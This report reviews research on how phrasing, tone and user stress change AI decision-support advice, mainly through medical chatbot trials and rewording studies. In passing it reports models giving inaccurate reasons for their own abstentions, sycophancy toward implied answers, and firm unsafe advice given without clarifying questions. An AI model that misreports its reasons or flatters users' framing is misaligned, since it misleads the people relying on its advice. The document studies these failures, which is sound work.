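# How user phrasing and stress affect the reliability of AI decision-support recommendations

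## What a recommendation's reliability means and how a request can change it

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, a ranking or a risk estimate and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use such systems to compare treatments and catch dangerous drug combinations. Military staffs use them to track units, plan supplies and select targets. Some newer systems run on large language models, which take in ordinary written language and write a reply, so users can word a request in any way, including ways no developer tried. That wording can change what the system recommends. People in these jobs are also often in a hurry, and the strain can change what they do with the recommendation. Both effects bear on how far anyone can trust the result.

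Decision-support software predates the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1970s, when it mostly collated information for jobs like assigning military housing or planning officer numbers. In the 2000s, designers moved towards systems that recommended decisions. Machine learning, in which software derives rules from data, has since produced systems whose workings users often cannot follow.

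It has also reduced the work around the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a US Army corps in which 20 people, using the Maven Smart System, did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds. Under that description a person still decides, but may have less time to check the advice.

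*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) limits its discussion of decision support to cases in which a human uses the system to make a decision, leaving out software that steers a missile or a drone swarm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some medical software as devices, draws a similar line. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), a program falls outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, it informs a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.

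A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same task, and it is judged by their joint result. Cohen and colleagues describe face recognition at an airport checkpoint, where the software shows "match" or "mismatch" and a security agent approves or vetoes its answer. An agent who approves everything adds nothing to the software, and one who vetoes at random makes the result worse, so the software's accuracy alone does not determine how well the checkpoint works.

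### Fixed fields and free text

Much decision-support software takes its inputs from a form. One of FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. The designer knows in advance what every input will be. FDA recommends that makers name the required inputs, explain how to obtain them, and have the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A doctor can still enter the wrong blood pressure, but the form does not record whether the doctor was anxious.

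A language model that takes free text has no such boundary around its input. The order of the facts, the tone, the spelling and the way the question is phrased are all part of the input along with the blood pressure, and any of them can affect the output. If the doctor leaves out the blood pressure, no empty box shows that it is missing.

Free text also makes it easier to use a system for tasks outside its intended purpose. Probasco and colleagues contrast a narrow tool, which works out from an image what a sniper at a given point could see, with products that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy" for identifying enemy units, analysing intelligence and proposing courses of action. They expect operators to use the all-purpose products for untested tasks, partly because conversation in plain language encourages people to treat the system as a companion. They based this forecast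 on product demonstrations in 2024 and did not observe operators at work, though nothing about a free-text box seems likely to prevent such use.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A system that is usually right can still be unreliable if its answers change when someone rewords the question, or if users can't tell its weak answers from its strong ones.

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns, or could be made to assign, to its recommendation being right. A language model's confidence can be measured in at least two ways. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used both, asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and also reading the probabilities they assign internally to each piece of text they produce. The second method works only if the provider exposes those probabilities. The Claude and Gemini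 providers did not do so in May 2024, when the researchers chose their models, so the study had to leave those models out.

A confidence score is of little use unless it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of recommendations that prove correct. Out of 100 recommendations with a confidence of 0.70, about 70 should be correct. If only 50 are, the system is overconfident, and a user who trusts the score will accept recommendations they should have checked.

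Abstention means declining to recommend, or asking for more information first. Researchers differ on what counts. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, includes cautious answers with a disclaimer on its spectrum of abstention. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, do not count a reply as abstention if it answers the question as written without enough caveats. The narrower sense is the useful one for a doctor, because a standard disclaimer after a firm "send her home" doesn't change the advice.

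The idea of software that can decline to answer goes back to at least 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to decline. The case may be ambiguous, because the available facts do not settle the answer, or it may be novel, too unlike the training data. An oddly worded request could plausibly cause either problem. Declining also lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives an answer. A system can reach very high accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, so developers have to weigh accuracy against coverage.

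### Three routes from a request to a bad outcome

A request can lead to a bad outcome in three ways, and a single case can involve more than one of them:

1. The user leaves out or distorts facts.
2. The facts are all there, but the model answers them differently because of the tone, a signal of urgency or an answer implied in the question.
3. The system gives its advice, and a user under strain makes bad use of it.

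Missing facts are the oldest of these problems. A patient may not know that a detail matters, and a nurse may have no time to type it, so a reply can fit the request and still be wrong for the patient. More training data would not necessarily help, because missing features can leave a case ambiguous however much a model has learned (Hendrickx and colleagues). The system would have to detect the gap and prompt the user for the missing fact. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of language models used by members of the public, who have the least reason to know which details matter. Regulators have given these users less attention. The FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support still covers only tools for health professionals, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's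 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

In a rewording test, researchers change the wording of a request, keep the facts the same, and check whether the recommendation changes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to five models from 2024 and 2025. For each patient, the models decided whether to advise care at home, an in-person visit, and a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original text. GPT-4o agreed with that majority in 91.7% of decisions, slightly more than the physicians' average of 90.5%. When the same cases were written in more emotional or colloquial language, its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points.

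A rewrite may change the clinical content of a case as well as its tone. For example, a patient who sounds more frightened may give a doctor some reason to think the pain is worse. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and of the patient's gender, the five models' accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The researchers accept that this check is imperfect, because two versions can get the same yes-or-no recommendation from doctors and still differ clinically. But the result makes it hard to attribute the whole drop to clinical differences.

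A request that implies an answer can have a similar effect through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want despite contrary evidence.

Wording can also change whether a model answers at all. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) includes an example in which GPT-4 picked a wrong option under the standard instructions and the correct one after the researchers added a clause encouraging it to hold back when unsure. This single example doesn't show how often that happens. Models can also abstain when they could have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" when that option was available, then removed the option and asked again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would have given 50%. When asked why they had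 abstained, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these cases to the question being unanswerable. So a prompt that invites caution can cause unnecessary abstention, and the model's stated reasons are a poor guide to which abstentions were unnecessary.

People can misuse advice even when the model works correctly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The FDA holds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because people don't have enough time to consider anything else. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns commanders about their own biases in stressful scenarios.

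The mechanism is plausible, but these documents offer little support for it. FDA cites one conference paper, published in 2004, when decision support looked very different. The wider research on reliance doesn't fill the gap by itself, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. How novices use advice in an online task may be a poor guide to how an intensive care nurse uses it at four in the morning.

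### Operator stress and urgency cues

Operator stress is the strain on a person from time pressure, workload or danger. An urgency cue is wording in a request that signals haste or danger. Either can easily occur without the other. For example, a calm doctor may type "urgent" out of habit, and an exhausted one may send a calmly worded request that leaves out the potassium result.

Many studies that seem to be about stress vary only the wording of the request. In the experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the emotional versions and the anxious, hedging ones. No frightened patients or rushed clinicians took part, and the researchers list the artificial rewriting among their limitations. An experiment like this can show that a model's answer changes with tone, but not which facts people leave out under stress or what they do with the reply.

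The strain of real danger is harder to study. Cohen and colleagues point out that a laboratory simulation of a combat vehicle cannot, realistically or ethically, make participants feel as much risk as they would in a war. Researchers can impose a deadline or add extra work, but these cause milder stress, so the results may understate the effects of danger.

Applying a finding about urgency cues to stressed users therefore requires assuming that stress shows up in their writing in roughly the way the researchers imitated it. That may be true, and the best evidence for it would be requests that people wrote while under stress.

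### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital tool estimates where a patient in the emergency department should go next. It gives "ward" a probability of 0.46, "intensive care" 0.38 and "discharge" 0.16. We assume for now that these probabilities are well calibrated. Should the tool recommend the ward or another test?

The answer depends on two costs. Call the cost of a wrong recommendation L, and the cost of asking for more information, mostly delay and staff time, c. A right recommendation costs nothing. If the probability that the leading option is right is p, recommending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and asking costs c. Recommending is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × L is smaller than c, which rearranges to:

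p > 1 − c/L

This is a version of Chow's rule, which Chow set out in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule with the cost of an error fixed at 1, so the threshold is 1 − c.

If L is 10 and c is 3, the threshold is 0.70. "Ward", at 0.46, is well below that, so it is a low-confidence recommendation, meaning one for which the system should ask for more information or hand the case back. Here, the tool should ask for another test.

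Now suppose a doctor types, "Ward or intensive care, now," and the tool replies, "Ward." The question offered two options, so the tool picked one and mentioned neither discharge nor a further test. The doctor may have had good grounds for ruling out discharge, but even then the probability of "ward" only rises to 0.46 divided by 0.84, or about 0.55, which is still under the threshold. Because the tool gave no number, the doctor sees the same answer as at a confidence of 0.95.

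The tool should sometimes take a user's hurry into account. Suppose a bus crash has filled the department, and each patient who occupies a bed while awaiting a test result keeps another in the corridor. Nothing about this patient has changed, so p is still 0.46. But waiting now does more harm, so c is now 6.

| Situation | Cost of asking (c) | Threshold (1 − c/L) | Expected cost of "ward" | Cheaper course |
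|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shift | 3 | 0.70 | 5.4 | Ask for another test |
| After the bus crash | 6 | 0.40 | 5.4 | Recommend "ward" and show the 0.46 |

An answer that was too weak to give on an ordinary shift is now justified, as long as the tool labels it as weak. A doctor who sees the 0.46 and the 0.38 knows that intensive care is a close second and can have someone check on the patient early.

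Letting c vary in this way requires only a small change to the mathematics. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of declining as c(x), which can differ from case to case. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, researchers in most of the literature treat this cost as a constant, though they grant that in reality it may vary. With three options, the leading one always has a probability of at least one third, so under the rule the tool never asks once c exceeds two thirds of L. In the example, c is six tenths of L, not far below that limit.

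Real urgency, then, is a reason to lower the threshold. The word "now" is some evidence of real urgency, and a tool could reasonably respond by checking how long the decision can wait, or by giving its best answer along with the 0.46. The word doesn't justify raising that number or hiding it. A tool fails if it gives the weak answer without labeling it as weak, or if it lowers its threshold because of the phrasing when waiting hasn't become more harmful.

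Hendrickx and colleagues stress that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are only estimates of the true probabilities, as a language model's normally are. If the tool showed a confidence of 0.75 in cases where it was right half the time, it would clear the 0.70 threshold and make a recommendation at an expected cost of 5, when asking would have cost 3.

Using a single figure for L is another simplification, because sending a patient who needs intensive care to a ward is presumably worse than the reverse. If that mistake has a loss of 20 and every other mistake still has a loss of 10, the expected loss is 9.2 for "ward" and 6.2 for "intensive care", so "intensive care" becomes the better recommendation even though it is less probable.

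FDA regulates software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Covington notes that the agency has not specified when a decision is "time critical". In the invented hospital, the same tool answering the same question about the same patient could be supporting a time-critical decision at one point and not at another within the same hour.

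## Members of the public asking chatbots what to do about symptoms

In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues found incomplete requests, advice that changed with the wording, and poor use of good advice. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), it is the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions. The researchers scored the decisions people made after using a chatbot, so they measured how well people and chatbots performed together.

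### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five actions was best: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying at university, so participants had to work out which details to pass on.

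The 1,298 participants were adults living in the UK who took part between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses in each of the four groups. In each response, the participant chose an action and listed the conditions that had influenced the choice. The list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched the doctors' list.

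The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned by the model in conversation | Right action, model alone |
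|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the ratio of right responses to wrong ones) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. If a third of the chatbot users were right, a little under half of the control group would be. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. All four tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

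Poor communication can explain only part of the result for actions. Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong action in nearly half of cases, and Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people using it. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at Mass General Brigham, offered a likely reason in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times report. She said the models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get far less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

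### What the users left out

To find out where the conversations went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

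One of the incomplete conversations concerned gallstones. The participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. The scenario included those missing details, which would have pointed towards gallstones, but someone without medical training had no particular reason to think they mattered more than the others.

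Bean told the New York Times that it might be partly the model's responsibility to know what to ask. Doctors interview patients to get details they might otherwise leave out, and a model could likewise have held back its recommendation until the user had said where the pain was. The trial's instructions did not prevent this. In some conversations, users added symptoms after a question from the model, which suggests that asking can work, though there were at most seven such conversations.

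Several users also relied mainly on closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which Bean and colleagues found constrained the models' replies. The invented doctor's "Ward or intensive care, now" has a similar effect. Another user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it later. Doing this makes the early suggestions worse, although it is a sensible way to test a person's judgement.

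### Similar messages and opposite advice

The trial's best-known result is a pair of conversations with GPT-4o about the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario. Both users described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes the words that differed. One user had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other had a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, which could be fatal advice for a real patient with this condition.

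Bean said of the pair that "very, very small words make very big differences". But the pair is not a clean rewording test, because the second user did not say that the headache started suddenly, which a doctor would want to know. The NHS lists an extremely painful headache that starts suddenly among the main symptoms of this kind of bleed, and it tells anyone who has one that does not go away to call 999, the UK emergency number.

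GPT-4o's second reply was still bad, because the user had reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are both on the same NHS list. A doctor who heard those symptoms along with "terrible headache" would presumably ask how the headache began before advising the user to lie down. The case therefore fits two categories, since the user left out a fact and the model gave firm advice without asking about it.

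The two messages do not show how much of the difference came from "suddenly" and how much from "worst ever". Some of it may have been chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same message. To separate these causes, researchers would have to send each message many times and change one word at a time. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes had such a large effect. Experiments that hold the clinical facts constant give firmer evidence about tone.

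Other errors in the transcripts had less to do with missing facts. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, "Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia" (a complication of pregnancy) in the other, and gave a narrow answer about it. In their summary of the study, Bean and colleagues say the models' answers changed dramatically when a user mentioned having returned from Saudi Arabia. In two more conversations, the model began with correct suggestions, then added wrong ones after the user supplied further details. Telling users to type in everything they know would therefore not fully solve the problem, because a true but irrelevant detail can also mislead a model.

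One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then, in the same conversation, "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in the UK. Most people would notice these mistakes, which would at least warn them to be careful with the rest of the advice. They have much less reason to question advice to rest in a dark room for a headache, because it sounds reasonable.

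### What users did with correct suggestions

Many users left a relevant condition out of their final answers even when the model had suggested it. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models had the full scenario. Users included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario test and the conversations, and by at least 34 more between the conversations and the users' answers.

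Part of the first loss may come from users who asked only what they should do, whereas the researchers asked the models directly for conditions. The breakdown also covers only the conditions people named, and the proportions could differ for the actions they chose. Even so, the second loss is large enough that better questions from the model would have fixed less than half of the problem with naming conditions.

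The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final responses, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34% correct, so the participants' own judgement added very little. A person without medical training has little basis for choosing between suggestions unless the model ranks them or gives a calibrated confidence for each.

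Some users relied too little on the chatbot's suggestion, while others may not have taken it in. A GP who worked on the study wrote in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when summarising their answer. Users who distrust the model need a reason to believe it, while those who lose the diagnosis in a long reply need a shorter one.

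Participants' trust in the chatbots did not match how well they had done with them. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at identifying conditions and no better at choosing an action. Nobody had told them their scores or how well the control group had done with a search engine. Two users in the transcript sample appeared to judge the model as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". That impression came from the style of the replies, which is a poor substitute for a measurement of the model's confidence.

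Some people used the chatbots successfully. In one conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues found that neither a medical exam nor simulated patients predicted these results, though a developer would probably try one of them to avoid recruiting 1,298 people. They added these comparisons after registering their plan for the main trial, to help explain what they had found.

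For the exam they used MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, where the usual pass mark is about 60%. They chose 236 questions that mentioned the scenarios' conditions and compared each model's score on them with the scores of the people who had used it. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in 26 of 30 comparisons for the action and in all 30 for the conditions. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not estimate users' scores by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

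For the second comparison, the researchers replaced each participant with GPT-4o. They instructed it to play a patient with no medical knowledge and to write short messages in everyday language. The simulated patient read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

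The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so they made the models look considerably safer than they were with people. Their choices also varied far less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulation could still have been useful if its scores had shown which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line through the scores for the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people did too. For actions, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For conditions, the lines were roughly flat, with slopes of −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

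Each of those slopes is based on only ten scenarios, with margins of error from ±0.25 to ±0.51. Some could therefore reflect a moderate relationship, and there is probably a weak one for GPT-4o on the choice of action. Even so, these relationships are too loose for a developer to skip testing with people. Exams and simulations both miss these failures. One likely reason the simulations missed them in this trial is that every simulated patient was the same model following the same instructions, and that model is unlikely to leave out the things a person would.

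### Healthy participants, old models and OpenAI's reply

The participants were paid £2.25 to act as if they were ill. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this design leaves out the urgency and stress of deciding about one's own life-threatening symptoms, so the trial provides no evidence about operator stress. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, similarly told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health.

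It is hard to tell which way using written scenarios instead of real patients biases the results. Someone with a real pain in their side may give a fuller account because they don't have to find the details in a page of text. But they may also be frightened, or keen to hear that it is nothing. The scenarios covered common conditions with fairly typical symptoms, so the results might differ for rarer illnesses.

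The models were also old when the paper came out, about 16 months after the last participant finished. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the model in the study had since been phased out and that ChatGPT's current models were significantly better at answering health questions. The company cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including in potentially urgent situations. It also said that current models were roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that it had since corrected some of the problems.

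The claim about follow-up questions is the most relevant because it deals directly with the incomplete messages. But "six times" means little without the starting rate, which could have risen from 2% of conversations to 12%, or from 15% to 90%. More questions also would not help users who had the right condition on their screen and left it out of their answer. Outsiders can't easily check what the company counted as a mistake, because the figures come from its internal data.

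Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do any better. In April 2026, their GP co-author wrote that studies of newer versions in triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) suggest the same problems remain. Results for models working alone are mixed. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested models on written psychiatric cases, each sent in a single message. GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0% of its 112 responses and GPT-5 in 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither model missed any of the 28 emergencies, but the cases were already written out, so no user had to decide what to mention.

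Data from real conversations are less encouraging. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan from December 2022 to February 2026. In all four countries, the share of health conversations rated high-risk rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. These results cast doubt on OpenAI's claim but don't refute it, because people chose what to ask and may have brought more serious problems to the later models as they came to trust them. A randomized trial avoids this problem by giving every group the same scenarios.

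The closest thing to a later trial is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, it randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were describing their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and instructed only to keep to health topics, let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.57% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a health professional.

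That result supports Bean's view that the model should ask more questions. It also suggests that the incomplete messages in the Oxford trial did not come only from play-acting, since people with real symptoms got better answers when the chatbot prompted them for more detail. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, and a list can contain the right diagnosis without the person acting on it, as happened with most of the correct suggestions in the Oxford trial.

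No known study has repeated the Oxford trial with a model from 2025 or 2026. Mahdi told Science News that he plans further studies in other languages and over time.

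## The same clinical facts in a different tone or with urgency cues

The two headache messages in the Oxford trial differed in a clinical fact as well as in tone, so comparing them can't show how much the tone mattered. A rewording test can separate the two effects because researchers change the tone and keep the clinical facts the same. Most published tests on medical cases used models that companies have since replaced. The results consistently show that tone can change a recommendation, but they differ on how often and in which direction.

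### How a rewording test works

One of the test messages in the study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, comes from a woman with melanoma. She writes that she has developed a rash on her arms and legs over the past few days, and asks whether it is a side effect of her treatment. A test on that message has four steps:

1. The researchers write a new version that keeps the facts and changes the manner. In the "colourful" version the patient opens with "Oh god" and adds an exclamation mark. In the "uncertain" version she thinks she has a rash and wonders whether she should "maybe" be concerned.
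2. Someone checks that the facts have survived.
3. The model answers both versions, several times each, under the same instructions.
4. The researchers compare the two sets of recommendations with each other and, if they have one, with a correct answer.

The second step is easy to neglect, because a language model usually does the rewriting and can produce thousands of versions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 60 case descriptions in a patient's voice, with written instructions not to add or remove facts. A doctor with emergency experience compared each rewrite with its source and rejected eight. Four had softened the signs of urgency, two had weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results, one had a relative speaking in place of the patient, and one had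 added "I don't have labs". The researchers replaced all eight. Otherwise, they would have counted some reasonable responses to a changed case as failures.

The repetition in the third step shows how many answers change by chance. If a rewrite changes 12 out of 100 recommendations, but sending the original again changes 5, only the difference of 7 is evidence that the wording had an effect.

### Measuring the change

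The simplest measure is the share of recommendations that change, whether for better or worse. If 7 of those 12 recommendations went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the share changed is 12% but accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see little effect, although 12 patients got different advice.

Neither measure registers a change in confidence that leaves the top recommendation alone. For that, researchers can use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two whole sets of probabilities. Call an option's probability p before the rewording and q after it, and let m be the average of the two. Then:

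distance = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

Each sum runs over all the options. The distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

Here are two ways in which a change of wording might move the probabilities of the invented hospital tool from earlier.

| Request | Ward | Intensive care | Discharge | Recommendation | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
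| Original | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 | Ward | 0 |
| Rewording A | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.16 | Intensive care | 0.07 |
| Rewording B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Ward | 0.30 |

For rewording A, the averages are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Discharge is unchanged, so it adds nothing to either sum. Each sum is 0.46 × log₂(0.46/0.42) + 0.38 × log₂(0.38/0.42), which is 0.0604 − 0.0549, or 0.0055. Their average is also 0.0055, and its square root is 0.07.

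So when two options are nearly level, a very small change in the probabilities can send the patient to a different department. Rewording B changes the probabilities much more but does not change the recommendation. However, the tool would stop asking for another test, because 0.80 is above the 0.70 threshold for an ordinary shift.

### Colourful and uncertain patients

Researchers based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have run three linked studies of tone, each with a stronger human comparison than the last. The first, *The Medium is the Message*, had no human readers of the rewritten cases. It tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med on 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people put health questions to doctors. The models wrote their advice freely, and a small language model then reduced each reply to three yes-or-no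 answers on whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, and have a test or referral.

Gourabathina and colleagues made nine versions of each case. They also sent the original again to measure how often the answers changed, and subtracted that rate as a baseline. The figures below are percentage points above this baseline, averaged over the four models.

| Rewrite | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
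|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The extra spaces inside words carried no clinical information, yet they changed about half as many home-care answers as the colourful language did. A good part of the apparent response to emotion may therefore be a response to any disturbance of the text.

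Colourful language also raised the share of patients whom the models wrongly told to manage at home, by 5.9 percentage points. Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so the models must have corrected enough other answers to offset these errors. Most of the rewrites also changed the advice about whether to come in for a visit more often for women than for men.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) added human readers in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They asked 36 medical students the same three questions about 800 texts. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. They also ran GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a larger Palmyra-Med on the same texts, and concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students.

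Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They measured stability by mutual information, which is roughly how much the answer to the original tells you about the answer to the rewrite. That measure is always low for anyone who gives nearly the same answer every time, and the models recommended a test or referral in almost every case and home care in almost none. A model that answers yes to 98 cases in 100 and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits, while a student who answers yes to half the cases and changes one answer in five scores 0.28. On those two questions, at least, the models could have scored as less stable without changing their answers more often.

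The students did respond strongly to a change of format. They recommended home care over 30% more often when they read AI-written summaries of simulated doctor-patient conversations than when they read the original case descriptions, while the models' answers barely changed on average. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have hidden or dropped clinical details. If so, the students reacted correctly to the text they were given, and the summaries were at fault.

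### Comparing models with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity*, published in September 2026, replaced the students with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. Gourabathina and colleagues also toned down the rewriting. The 2025 instructions had called for "wow" and "woah", but the new ones allowed one or two intensifiers per sentence. One rewrite added "really" to a person's statement that their arms sometimes hurt after sneezing.

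In the study's most striking result, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy in deciding whether a patient should come in was 0.953 on the original cases and 0.736 on the colourful rewrites. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers among patients who needed a visit and the share among those who did not. It suits this question because a model that always gave the more common answer would have an ordinary accuracy of about 85% but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The researchers warn, however, that the two figures cover different cases. The baseline pools four collections, including exam-style descriptions written by professionals, while the tone rewrites cover only the two collections with messages in a patient's voice.

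A fairer comparison stays within each of those two collections. These are ordinary accuracies, averaged over the three decisions.

| Collection | Reader | Original | Colourful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% |
| Cancer messages | GPT-4o | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| Cancer messages | Physicians | 89.9% | 85.0% |

GPT-4o lost about ten points in both collections and the physicians about five, so the mix of cases does not explain the model's drop. The physicians' real loss was probably smaller, because those who read the original had also set the correct answers, which gave them an advantage over those who read the rewrite.

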